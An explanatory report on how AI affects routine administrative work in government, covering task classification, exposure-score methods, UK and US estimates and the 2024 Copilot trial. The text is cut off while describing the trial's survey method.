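# AI and Routine Work in Government: Do Public Servants Change Tasks or Lose Their Jobs?

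## What it means for a public servant's job to change or disappear

A public servant is someone who works for a government body. Teachers, nurses and police officers count as public servants in many countries, but the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) in government is mostly about the administrative staff who assess tax returns, decide benefit claims, issue permits, answer questions from the public and keep records. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, put the headcount of the UK Civil Service alone at 557,825.

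Governments say that AI will take routine tasks off these staff and leave them more time for work that needs judgment. Some of the same governments also want fewer staff. *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (Darroch, 2026) reported a Dutch plan to cut 25,000 officials from the payroll by 2035, partly by using AI. Often both statements are true, and explaining why requires defining some terms.

### Tasks, jobs and posts

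A task is a single activity at work, such as checking a form or hearing an appeal. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one person. A post is a position in the budget, whether or not anyone fills it. Much of the confusion about government jobs comes from mixing up tasks, which AI affects, with posts, which budget cuts affect.

Estimates of automation risk can change a lot depending on whether they are based on whole occupations or on the tasks within them. Raphaela Hyee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the standard example in *Technological change and the labour market*. A well-known 2017 forecast put 47% of US jobs at risk of automation. The OECD's own later estimate, which paid more attention to how much tasks differ within one occupation, was 10% for the United States and 14% on average across countries. These figures are much too old to use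 as forecasts now, but the difference between the two estimates came largely from recognising that a job with some automatable tasks usually has others that are not.

Employers can't always hand every automatable task in a job to a machine, because some tasks are hard to separate from the person who does the rest. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson build a model on this kind of indivisibility, using expense claims as their example. Most professionals who travel for work file their own receipts, even though this isn't their main job, because only the traveller knows why the money was spent. Many tasks in a benefits office are similar. For example, the caseworker who interviewed a claimant is usually the right person to write the note of the interview.

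Job titles are a poor guide to the tasks a job involves. Ledingham and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. This measure is called exposure, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone uses AI for the task. About 65% of the variation in exposure was between tasks within the same role, while profession and grade together explained 4%. Adverts don't exactly match the work recruits end up doing, but the result is a strong reason not to judge a person's prospects by their grade.

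### Routine and non-routine work

Roughly, a routine task is one that a person can do by following explicit rules, while a non-routine task needs judgment, persuasion, or adaptation to people and places. A benefits office has both. Its staff repeatedly answer the same procedural questions, such as how to apply and which documents to send. This work is routine because someone can write the answers in advance. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes a chatbot in the state of Georgia for which 30 prepared question-and-answer pairs covered the vast majority of what people asked.

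Deciding an unemployment claim is non-routine work when the claimant and the former employer give different accounts of how the job ended. The decision can depend on whether the employer fired the claimant or laid them off, so somebody has to weigh the two accounts, ask further questions, and notice when a document does not fit.

Older computers were mostly limited to routine tasks. Hyee points out that AI increasingly reaches non-routine mental work as well, so "routine" no longer covers everything AI might do. The Roosevelt Institute's report describes a case close to the example above. Nevada set out to build a tool for its backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. The tool would transcribe the hearing, summarise the evidence and draft an analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, which a human reviewer would then accept or override.

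### Automation and augmentation

Automation means a machine does a task that a worker used to do. Augmentation means a machine helps a worker do a task better or faster. At the US border, a Customs and Border Protection system combines radar, radio and camera signals, detects possible threats and shows them to an agent. The system now monitors the feeds continuously, which operators used to do, but agents still evaluate the alerts.

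In *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?*, Resh, Ming and colleagues (2025) study several hundred US federal occupations. They divide what this section calls augmentation into support for existing skills, where staff can carry on much as before with a better tool, and transformation of skills, where they must learn to work differently. An AI system scored each occupation's main skills, and the averages were 3.56 for support, 3.31 for transformation and 2.38 for replacement of human tasks. Even in clerical occupations, which had the highest replacement scores, the assessments described routine subtasks being partly automated but no positions being eliminated. The researchers conclude that it is a mistake to make blunt workforce cuts on the assumption that AI will displace staff.

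The scores are not enough to support that conclusion. They are an AI system's assessments of what happens to skills, made with a method the researchers call a prototype, and they do not show how many people an office needs afterwards. Suppose ten caseworkers each decide 20 claims a week, 200 in all. An AI tool then finds the relevant rules for them, and each can decide 25. This is pure augmentation, since people still make every decision, but eight people can now do the work of ten. If claims are piling up, the other two will be busy for a long time, but otherwise the office has two more posts than it needs.

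Even an accurate claim that a tool "only assists" staff does not show whether posts will be lost. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that technology which makes workers more productive can reduce employment when employers have little room to expand output. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds that nobody can infer the net effect on employment from a machine's productivity alone.

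### Four outcomes, and the person never hired

When AI takes over part of an office's work, four things can happen to a post and the person in it, and a fifth can happen to someone who doesn't hold a post.

| Outcome | The post | The person | Where it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task mix changes | Stays | Keeps the post and does different work | In how staff spend their time |
| Nobody replaces a leaver | Goes | Had resigned or retired anyway | In headcount, but not in dismissals |
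| The employer moves the holder | Goes | Has another job with the same employer | In the office's headcount, perhaps not in the government's |
| The employer dismisses the holder | Goes | Loses the job | In dismissal figures |
| The office hires nobody | Goes, or never comes into being | Works elsewhere, or has no work | In job adverts, if anywhere |

A worker's task mix is how their time is divided among different kinds of task. Governments usually promise that this mix will change, but the change isn't always pleasant. According to the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, chatbots shorten calls and leave staff with the more specialised cases, so staff work faster, on the hardest cases, with people the chatbot has already failed to help. The institute says many government jobs are "merely getting more complicated".

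A government can shrink without dismissing anyone by cutting posts as people leave, which is called attrition. Thompson recommends it to employers when automation makes a job require more expertise but employ fewer people. "That's something you can manage through attrition," he says in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. A minister who promises no compulsory redundancies can therefore still cut posts. Redeployment, which means moving employees whose tasks have disappeared into other jobs with the same employer, is harder to classify. The employee still has a job but the office has one fewer, so the employee and the office's manager can honestly disagree about whether AI eliminated a job there.

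Published totals often mix these outcomes. The Roosevelt Institute cites 23,000 US federal workers who left in early 2025 through "buyout, firing, or resignation", which combines at least two rows of the table. The figure is also weak evidence about AI, since the same report argues that governments were deciding to downsize before the technology could do the work. Even in an office with a new AI tool, a post may have disappeared because the government ran out of money or stopped doing the task altogether.

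Job losses are easiest to miss when they take the form of people never being hired. Ledingham and colleagues looked for this in the UK job adverts, comparing kinds of role by how exposed they were to AI before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Exposure made little difference in the first year after the release. In the second year, kinds of role with exposure one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary gap between roles) had about 10% fewer adverts. A kind of role typically had three adverts a month. The study is observational and did not track which departments used AI, so budget cuts that happened to fall on clerical work could produce the same pattern. Still, if AI is quietly reducing government employment, a fall in job adverts is the first sign one would expect to see.

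Hiring fewer people does not always mean that someone loses out, though. Before 2025 many American governments could not fill their posts. In Hawaii one public sector job in four was empty, and applications for government jobs across the country had halved between 2021 and 2022. If AI does the work of a post that has been vacant for two years, the public gets a service it was not getting. Any loss falls on people who would eventually have applied, and researchers cannot identify them to interview them.

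### How a government differs from other employers

Most research on automation and jobs concerns private firms. Four differences matter when carrying its results over to a government office.

A government agency gets its money from a budget rather than from sales. In a firm, automation can create jobs through what Hyee calls the productivity effect, in which lower costs lead to lower prices, customers buy more, and the firm needs more people to serve them. A tax authority that halves the cost of processing a return does not receive twice as many returns. Its caseload, the number of cases it must handle, depends mainly on law and population. Cheaper processing can still lead to more or better service, but only if whoever controls the budget lets the agency keep the savings, which otherwise go back to the finance ministry.

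Dismissal is harder because civil service law commonly restricts the grounds for it. SIGMA's indicator *Objectivity of criteria for termination of employment in civil service legislation* assesses how objective those grounds are. Agreements or political promises may also set an employment floor, a minimum number of staff that an agency must keep. In the model in Pieroni and Rossello Roig's *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (2026), once routine staffing reaches its floor, more AI cannot reduce it further, and the agency has to use the technology alongside its expert staff instead.

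Government pay follows fixed scales. A firm can pay a clerk more when the clerk's remaining work becomes more demanding, but a government office usually has to regrade the post first. In Pieroni and Rossello Roig's model, the agency therefore adjusts much more by changing the kinds of staff it employs than by changing what each person earns.

Finally, elected politicians decide staffing in government, unlike in most private businesses. In the Dutch case, the responsible minister partly justified the cuts by citing a series of non-binding motions in which parliament had asked for 20% more productivity through AI, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Pieroni and Rossello Roig assume that visible changes in headcount hurt politicians in either direction, because growth looks wasteful and cuts look like worse service. The balance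 of these pressures varies by country and year, and it can't be determined from even a very good estimate of hours saved.

### How both claims can be true

In a hypothetical tax office, 100 staff each spend half the week on routine tasks and half on other work. If AI halves the hours needed for the routine tasks, there is enough routine work for 25 people and enough other work for 50, so 75 people can do all of it. Each of them then spends a third of the week on routine tasks instead of half. A minister who predicted a shift towards judgment and a union that predicted fewer posts would both be right.

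If the office had kept all 100 posts and used the spare time for more audits, the routine share of work would have fallen further, to a quarter. An observer therefore cannot tell from a falling routine share whether posts have been cut.

A fall in the share of routine work may not mean that anyone's job has changed. Suppose an office has 50 clerks who do only routine work and 50 inspectors who do none. AI halves the clerks' work and 25 clerks leave. Routine work drops from a half to a third of the office's work, but everyone who remains does exactly what they did before. Agency-wide figures have this problem. Pieroni and Rossello Roig found that in US federal agencies the share of routine jobs fell as the workforce shifted towards AI-exposed occupations, and they read this as reallocation rather than displacement. But the share alone would look the same whether clerks had moved up or had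 left while specialists were hired.

There is a long precedent for fewer people doing more demanding work. Autor and Thompson found that the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. Computers had taken over recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, which left the clerks with the problem-solving. The effect depends on which tasks go, as well as how many. Stock and inventory clerks were just as open to computerisation, but computers took over their more expert tasks and left the counting and stacking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

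Autor and Thompson attribute the fall in the number of accounting clerks to fewer people being qualified for the work that remained. They acknowledge that productive clerks may instead have run out of bookkeeping to do, but their model excludes this by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower cost. The second explanation seems a better fit for a government office with a caseload fixed by law. If so, the remaining staff would have more interesting work without the scarcity that raised the accounting clerks' pay.

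A claim that AI will "free up" staff, or that it will replace them, is therefore several claims at once. Anyone judging one should work through them in this order, since most of the later steps depend on the earlier ones:

1. Sort the office's tasks into routine and non-routine, going by what staff do and not by their job titles.
2. Measure the hours that AI saves on those tasks.
3. Find out where the saved hours go.
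4. Calculate how many posts the caseload still needs.
5. Allow for job protection, pay scales and politics, and look at what became of staff when governments automated work before.
6. Check the answer against workforce data, any announced cut, and what public servants themselves expect.

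## Sorting a public job into routine and non-routine tasks

The usual way to sort tasks comes from economic research on computers rather than on AI or government. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, examined what computers do at work, task by task, to explain why American employers that bought them in the late twentieth century also tended to hire more graduates.

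### The 2003 definition and its five categories

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit, programmed rules. A task is non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as code. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, neither a good driver nor a programmer can write down everything that driving involves.

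Autor and colleagues define a task as routine if someone can write the rules for doing it, regardless of how dull or frequent it is. They counted reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as non-routine because nobody could write those rules. By that standard, a clerk who types handwritten forms into a database all day is doing partly non-routine work. Most people would still call the work routine because the clerk only has to follow instructions, and a minister who promises to take routine work off public servants probably means it in this everyday sense.

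The economists used five categories. The last column here adds an example from a benefits office.

| Category | Examples from 2003 | Expected effect of computers | In a benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-routine analytic | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing | Make workers more productive | Weighing conflicting evidence |
| Non-routine interactive | Persuading, selling, managing people | Make workers more productive | Interviewing a claimant |
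| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Replace workers | Calculating a payment |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers | Sorting the post |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little either way | Cleaning the waiting room |

They then wrote the argument as an equation for the output of an economy:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

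Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital. β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters. C is added to L_R, so computers can fully substitute for routine workers. The bracket multiplies L_N, so more routine processing makes each hour of non-routine work worth more.

In the model, routine pay falls with the price of computing because employers won't pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs. Cheaper computing also leads employers to buy more processing, which raises the value of non-routine work, and some workers move into it. A 1% fall in the price of computing raises non-routine pay relative to routine pay by 1/β per cent, or 2% if β is a half. The economy ends up doing more routine processing with fewer people. The assumption that workers move in response to pay is the part that fits a government office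 worst, because government pay scales hardly respond to such changes.

### What the data showed

To test this, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did in their jobs over several decades. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US Department of Labor handbook whose examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The economists chose one scale for each category. Mathematical reasoning stood for analytic work, and responsibility for directing and planning for interactive work. For routine cognitive work, they used a scale that measures how far a job requires keeping to set limits, tolerances or standards. One of the handbook's examples for that scale is a government clerical task, preparing and verifying voter lists from official records. Finger dexterity and eye-hand-foot coordination covered the two manual categories.

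They attached these ratings to census and labour survey records from 1960 to 1998 and converted each score to a percentile of the 1960 distribution of jobs, so that the average job in 1960 scored 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score rose by 6.8 points for non-routine analytic work and 11.5 for non-routine interactive work. It fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive work and 4.3 for routine manual work, though both had grown in the 1960s. The shift was larger in industries that adopted computers faster, a link that was absent in the 1960s, before computers could have caused it. They estimated that task changes explained 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates over the period.

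Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. For example, the Department of Labor's careers handbook described secretaries in 1976 as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers, and in 2000 as people who trained new staff and did research on the internet.

Points on these scales show rank, not share of working time, so a fall of 8.7 does not mean that 8.7% of the week moved to other tasks. The scales are also rough measures of the tasks people do. When the economists replaced each one with a blend of several, the link between computers and routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, but their earlier routine work explained only about a tenth of the differences in adoption between industries. The trends cover all sectors, but the test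 that used computer investment figures excluded government. The study is good evidence of how computers changed American work in general, but fairly weak evidence about any particular tax office.

### Whole occupations or single tasks

An assessor can label whole occupations or individual tasks as routine or non-routine. Labelling occupations takes little effort, and it matches the way statistical offices count workers, which allows comparisons between countries and over decades. Occupation ratings have also had some success in predicting where employment would grow more slowly. Hyee describes a check on 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, in which employment grew by 6% in the half of occupations that researchers had rated most at risk of automation and by 18% in the other half. Clerical support workers were among the few groups that shrank.

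For a single office, tasks are a better unit to sort by than occupations. Sorting by occupation misses any change that happens under an unchanged job title, which the 2003 results suggest could be nearly half of the change.

If an assessor splits "check a document" too finely, into opening a file, finding a date and comparing it with another date, every piece looks easy to automate, but the list leaves out knowing which documents deserve a second look. A task can also mean different things in different jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that proofreading is a chore for a professor and a core skill for an editorial assistant. The assessor therefore has to record which job each task belongs to as well as what the task is.

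### Where the list of tasks comes from

An official task list is the easiest starting point, and one that different assessors can share. In the United States, a database called O*NET has replaced the 2003 study's handbook. O*NET OnLine's *Eligibility Interviewers, Government Programs* covers the people who decide claims for welfare, unemployment benefits, social security and public housing. It groups ten job titles, from case manager to workforce advisor.

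People may disagree about which tasks in a public job are routine, because a single task can combine both kinds of work. *Eligibility Interviewers, Government Programs* lists the occupation's core tasks, one of which is to compile, record and evaluate personal and financial data to check that it is complete and to determine eligibility. Recording is routine but evaluating often isn't, so classifying the whole task as one or the other largely decides how routine the job appears. The list also doesn't show how many hours a given office spends on each task.

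Job adverts are more specific because each describes a real post with one employer, but they cover only the posts employers are trying to fill. For *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) extracted tasks from UK Civil Service adverts. They found that the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had 16% of the staff but 3% of the adverts. Junior grades, which do much of the routine administration, were also under-represented. Averaging the task mix over those adverts would probably make the Civil Service look less routine than it is.

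To measure the hours spent on routine tasks, an assessor needs some form of time diary, and American benefits offices already keep one. In random moment sampling, a system picks a worker and a moment in the working day, and the worker reports what they were doing. *IM/CC Random Moment Sample (RMS) Observation Program and Activity Definitions* (2015), from the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, gives one state's rules. If 60% of the answers describe routine activities, routine work takes about 24 hours of a 40-hour week. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about two hours either way. With 50 answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 29 hours, so a small office has to sample for a long time to collect enough answers.

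These diaries are meant to divide administrative costs among government programmes, so their codes follow the funding, and a typed form and a difficult interview may get the same code. The answers also depend on memory, and few people can remember what they were doing at a particular minute several days earlier. Minnesota samples staff by email, and according to *Bulletin 17-32-03* they had seven calendar days to answer until 2016, when the limit became three business days. Staff who think a diary will be used to decide whether they keep their jobs have a good reason to report more judgment and less typing. Wisconsin DCF assures staff in capital letters that the sampling is not a device for evaluating them.

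The software caseworkers use to handle claims usually logs who opened a claim and when the decision went out. These logs cover every case and don't depend on memory. Route Fifty's *Visibility into worker performance is key for states* (2026), a trade press article, argues for continuous monitoring of staff who handle SNAP, the American food aid programme, because random samples can miss high-risk cases and patterns tied to particular workers. The article is about payment errors, but sampling tasks has the same problem, since a rare, slow kind of case can take up much of the week and hardly appear in a sample. However, logs don't record a colleague's advice, and a claim left open while the caseworker takes a phone call looks like work on that claim. Routine steps tend to leave entries while thinking doesn't, so logs probably overstate the routine share of the job.

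The best course is probably to count cases from the log, take hours from the diary, and then sit with a few caseworkers for a day to find work that neither one records.

The date of the evidence also matters, because a rule change can alter the task mix without any new technology. States can treat most households as eligible for food aid if they already qualify for certain other support. USDA's *SNAP admin workload management matrix* lists less work for caseworkers among the benefits of this policy, because claimants have to prove less. If a state adopts the policy in the same year as it buys a document-reading tool, anyone comparing diaries from before and after will credit the tool with hours that the policy saved.

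### Why "routine" no longer means "what a machine can do"

When Autor, Levy and Murnane classified a task as routine in 2003, they were also predicting that a computer would take it over. They limited this prediction to the technology of the time, noting that pattern-recognition programs were under development but had so far played little part. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, still called the difficulty of automating work that needs adaptability, common sense and creativity "immense", but he also observed that computer scientists were building machines that learn from human examples.

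Those machines are now ordinary office software. Autor and Thompson explain that current AI learns unstated rules from examples, so it no longer matters much whether anyone can write the rules down. They say AI has "arguably" overcome Polanyi's paradox, and for most written office work it now has. The 2003 study gave legal writing as an example of non-routine work, and a current model can draft it in minutes.

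In one office in Brazil's Federal District, the routine and non-routine categories do not predict which tasks go to AI. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes how a public servant there drafts a decision. The public servant puts the legal question to a custom AI without any personal details, and the AI outlines the legal grounds using the unit's own collection of law. The public servant then adds the facts of the case outside the tool, and the head of the unit validates the result. Finding and arranging legal grounds is non-routine analytic work in the 2003 scheme. Copying in the facts of a case is highly routine, but a person does it because the office keeps personal data away from the AI.

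Some rule-bound steps stay with people because the law requires it. Deciding on food aid for a household with one payslip and no savings is close to arithmetic, and a computer could have done it in 1990. But US law requires state agency staff to make the decision, as *Study Design and References* explains, although contractors may screen applicants and help them apply. FRAC's *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity*, a fact sheet from an anti-hunger group, lists similar requirements for unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the health cover programme for people on low incomes.

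Such rules establish who makes a decision, but not how much of the preparation a machine may do. In a pilot that began at four UK planning authorities in autumn 2025, software lists the personal details it finds in a document, and an officer confirms which ones to black out. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, stress that the officer remains legally accountable. The officer could still spend either ten minutes or ten seconds on each confirmation.

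Several researchers have proposed replacements for the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks. *AI and jobs* prefers simple versus complex tasks, or expert versus non-expert ones. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) argues for scoring tasks on many dimensions, including creativity and social intelligence. Simple versus complex is not a much better guide to what AI can do, since models now handle plenty of complex work. Expertise is more useful because it helps to predict what happens to the job that remains, as it did for the accounting and stock clerks. Autor and Thompson found that in basic clerical jobs the routine tasks were often the most expert part of the work, whereas in jobs with more discretion routine tasks were mostly supporting chores.

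It seems best for a public office to keep "routine" as a description of the job, and to ask separately whether AI can now do each task to the standard the office needs and whether a person has to do it anyway, because of the law or the office's own decision. Many forecasts cover only the first question. The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026) concludes that theoretical estimates often exaggerate job losses because they consider what is technically feasible but neglect what is economically viable or politically acceptable.

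### A caseworker's week, sorted twice

In this invented example, a caseworker works 40 hours a week in a benefits office. Data entry, document checks, standard letters and status enquiries, which are routine in the everyday sense, take 24 of those hours. Interviews, disputed claims and weighing evidence take the other 16. The office's AI tools can read its files, and its rules require a public employee to hold every interview and make every eligibility decision.

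| Task | Hours | AI can do | Stays with her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry | 8 | 7 | 1 (missing or contradictory records) |
| Document checks | 7 | 5 | 2 (confirming eligibility, as the rules require) |
| Standard letters | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Status enquiries | 5 | 4 | 1 (callers who can't use an automated service) |
| **Routine total** | **24** | **20** | **4** |
| Interviews | 8 | 3 (preparation and notes) | 5 |
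| Disputed claims | 5 | 2 (summarising the file, drafting reasons) | 3 |
| Weighing evidence | 3 | 1 (finding inconsistencies) | 2 |
| **Non-routine total** | **16** | **6** | **10** |
| **Week** | **40** | **26** | **14** |

Under the old sort, 24 hours of the week go to the machine, and under the new one, 26 do. In the new sort, 4 of the routine hours stay with the caseworker and 6 of the non-routine hours go to the machine, so handing AI all the routine hours and nothing else would misassign ten hours of the week. Interview notes, for example, could only be written by the interviewer when nobody recorded the conversation, but a model can draft them from a recording.

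Interviews, disputes and evidence made up 40% of her old week and make up 10 of the remaining 14 hours, or about 71%.

The 26 hours depend on the office's rules as much as on the technology. A voice model can ask interview questions, and if the office let it hold the straightforward interviews, perhaps another 3 hours would move, raising the total to 29. If a court ruled that a person must check every document, 5 hours would return to the caseworker, lowering the total to 21. None of these hours is saved yet, because the caseworker still has to read each drafted letter before it goes out and correct any that are wrong.

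## Estimating and measuring the hours AI can save

The 26 hours in that caseworker's week are an estimate that somebody made by judging how much of each of her tasks AI could do. Most published figures about AI and government jobs come from the same method, applied to a longer list of tasks and often with an AI model making the judgments. The other approach is to give staff a tool and measure how much time they save.

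For the UK Civil Service, the most detailed estimate works out at about 13 hours saved a week for each post that AI would change, but the government's largest trial found a saving of about two. Part of the gap arises because the estimate assumes that AI takes over tasks completely, while the trial tested an assistant from late 2024 that helped people with emails and documents. The rest comes from weaknesses in both the estimate and the trial.

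### How researchers build an exposure score

Two methods lie behind much of this work. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the first in 2021, and it starts from human abilities:

1. Take ten things that AI systems do, such as translating, recognising images, recognising speech and playing strategy games.
2. Ask a large number of people how closely each of the ten relates to each of 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension or manual dexterity.
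3. Add up the ten answers for each ability. The total is that ability's exposure, A.
4. For each occupation, average A over all the abilities, giving more weight to the ones the occupation needs most.

Written out, the last step is:

Exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

L is the level of the ability that the occupation requires, and I is the ability's importance to the occupation. The result ranks occupations, but it has no unit and cannot be converted into hours. It also does not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that does the work.

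In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and her co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, had raters judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes without making the result worse. The possible answers were yes with a chat model alone, yes but only with extra software built around the model, and no. Suppose a clerk has ten tasks, of which a chat model alone could speed up two, extra software is needed for four, and the other four are rated no. The clerk's exposure is 20% if only the first group counts, 60% if the tasks that need extra software count in full, and 40% if they count for half. All three figures come from the same ratings, so a headline percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it counts the tasks that need extra software.

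People did one set of Eloundou's ratings and GPT-4 did another, and the two sets broadly agreed. But both sets are opinions that nobody checked by timing people as they did the tasks.

### Estimates for public employers

Dobbs, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption Ready?*, applied Felten's score to the 1.1 million people who worked for Canadian governments at the 2021 census. They found 74% of them in highly exposed occupations, compared with 56% of all Canadian workers. They then added a measure of complementarity, meant to separate occupations where AI would mostly assist workers from those where it would mostly take over their tasks. In the public sector, 49% of workers were in the second group (high exposure, low complementarity), compared with 29% of all workers. The share was 58% in the federal government, which employs many administrative and finance staff, and 31% in municipalities,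 which employ firefighters and landscapers.

This shows fairly well where to look first. It can't show how many hours AI could save, because each of the 500 or so occupations gets a single score. UK job adverts show how rough a single score is. When Ledingham and colleagues scored two official descriptions of an economist's job, one got 0.74 and the other 0.65, on either side of the 0.7 threshold researchers often use for automation. The scores for the 2,773 economist posts in the adverts were spread widely around both.

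Their study, *Beyond Automation*, is the one that estimates hours. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each task in the job adverts an exposure score from 0 to 1, with 0.7 or more counted as high. Adverts don't say how long tasks take, so the researchers assumed that the first task listed takes the most time and that each later one takes three-quarters as much as the one before. One of their examples is a post in visa processing, shown here with each task's share of time converted into hours of a 37-hour week.

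| Task in the advert | Score | Hours a week | Counts as high? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing visit visa applications | 0.8 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Remote printing for casework | 0.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Complex visa applications | 0.6 | 6.3 | No |
| Improving services | 0.4 | 4.7 | No |
| Managing change | 0.3 | 3.6 | No |
| Staff matters | 0.2 | 2.7 | No |

The two high tasks take 19.7 hours, or 53% of the week. The researchers treat a post as removable only if high tasks fill at least 80% of the week, so this post stays. Its holder gains 19.7 hours for other work, worth about £20,500 of a £38,680 salary. If the threshold were 50%, the post would disappear and the whole salary would count as saved.

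After weighting the adverts to match the actual workforce of 516,150 full-time equivalents, they estimate that 6.7% of posts are over the 80% line. Staff in another 76% would keep their jobs and save a total of 5.2 million hours a week, which gives the 13 hours per post. The remaining 18% would be unaffected. The removable posts are worth £1.1 billion a year and the freed time £5.2 billion.

The same paper reports that about 18% of Civil Service jobs "could be fully automated". That figure comes from a different method, a statistical procedure that groups adverts by the average and spread of their task scores. It doesn't apply the 80% rule, and it counts adverts without weighting them to the workforce. Anyone quoting the study should say which count they mean, since one is nearly three times the other.

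The order-of-tasks assumption matters little, because giving every task equal time changes the totals only slightly. The 80% line matters much more, and the researchers chose it by judgment. When a post crosses that line, they count the whole salary as saved, although someone may still need to do up to a fifth of the work. Most of the researchers worked for the Government Digital Service, which promotes AI across the UK government and ran the trial described below. I wouldn't reject the estimate for any of these reasons, but the 5.2 million hours come from a scoring rule and are not time that anyone has saved.

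The US federal scores from Resh and colleagues are based on nine items per occupation: three areas of knowledge, three skills and three abilities. GPT-5.2 rated each item from 1 to 5, with separate runs for support, transformation and replacement. Voucher examiners and secretaries were among the clerical jobs with the highest replacement scores, while pilots and wildlife refuge managers had the lowest.

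Some of the scores are hard to believe. Cash processing got 1 out of 5 for replacement, and clerical work in foreign languages got 2, though machines have counted money for decades and translation is among the things language models do best. The averages also differ within the paper. Support leads replacement by nearly 1.2 points in the introduction, but by only 0.8 in the results for white-collar jobs. Running the system again with GPT-4o gave much the same ranking, which suggests the scores are consistent. But both models used the same library, which included older exposure studies such as Felten's and Eloundou's, so to some extent the scores repeat what earlier researchers thought.

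The estimate British politicians are most likely to have heard comes from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister. In 2024 it said that AI could partly automate over 40% of public sector tasks and save about a fifth of the workforce's time. Critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, pointed out that the institute had relied on GPT-4 to rate whether AI could do the tasks.

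That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the two studies above, and using human raters instead would not help much. They would also be guessing if asked whether AI could halve the time for "maintain case records". The more serious problem with the Blair Institute's figure is the step from tasks to time, because a claim about a fifth of everybody's time has to rest on measured hours.

### What happened to a forecast from 2017

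In 2017 another British think tank, Reform, made an estimate that is now old enough to check. Its report, *Work in Progress*, said that websites and chatbots could replace almost 250,000 public sector administrators by 2030, and up to 90% of administrative staff in central government departments.

The Civil Service had about 419,000 staff that year, and it now has more than 550,000. Leaving the European Union and the pandemic both created work that Reform could not have counted. Staff have shifted towards higher grades since then, but by Ledingham and colleagues' figures, the three most junior grades still hold a little over half the staff. With four years left until 2030, nothing close to a 90% cut has happened.

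The forecast failed for two reasons. The first was that the chatbots of 2017 could not do the work, though today's models can do much of it. The second was that Reform assumed a post would go if a machine could do the task, leaving out new duties and everything else that determines how many people a government employs. An estimate made this year could still have that second flaw, even if it accounts for much better AI.

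### Old scores and new models

An exposure score describes AI as it was at the time of rating or, usually, somewhat earlier. Felten's ten applications, which include playing real-time video games, predate the chatbots that offices now use. An AI model that rates tasks has a similar lag, because its information about AI comes from text written before its training ended.

By late 2026 the strongest models work as agents that open files, run calculations, check their own results and carry on for hours without someone prompting each step. Scores from 2023 or 2024 were mostly based on AI used in a chat window, so they are probably too low for tasks with many steps.

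About a third of the tasks the UK study extracted scored between 0.5 and 0.7, just short of "high". If AI can now do those as well, the time freed in the posts that remain rises from 5.2 million to 9.6 million hours a week. In the visa post, raising the rating of the complex applications to "high" would leave 70% of the week exposed. Raising "improving services" to "high" as well would bring that to 83% and put the post over the threshold, though the work itself would be the same.

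Newer AI raters don't always give higher scores, though. For negotiation skills in federal contracting, GPT-4o rated the potential for replacement at 3, while the more capable GPT-5.2 rated it at 2, with the explanation that a person still has to do the bargaining. An old study may therefore score a given task too high or too low. For any score more than a year old, the safest course is to test a current system on the office's five or six largest tasks.

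### What the trials found

The largest British trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, to 20,000 government employees from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported as its main finding that the assistant saved 26 minutes per person per day, or 13 working days a year. In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a minister called the methodology "robust".

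The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial, in which 7,115 people chose a range for how much time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts assigned each person the midpoint of their range, or 60 minutes for the top one, and averaged the results. Nobody recorded how long the work took before the trial, and there was no comparison group.

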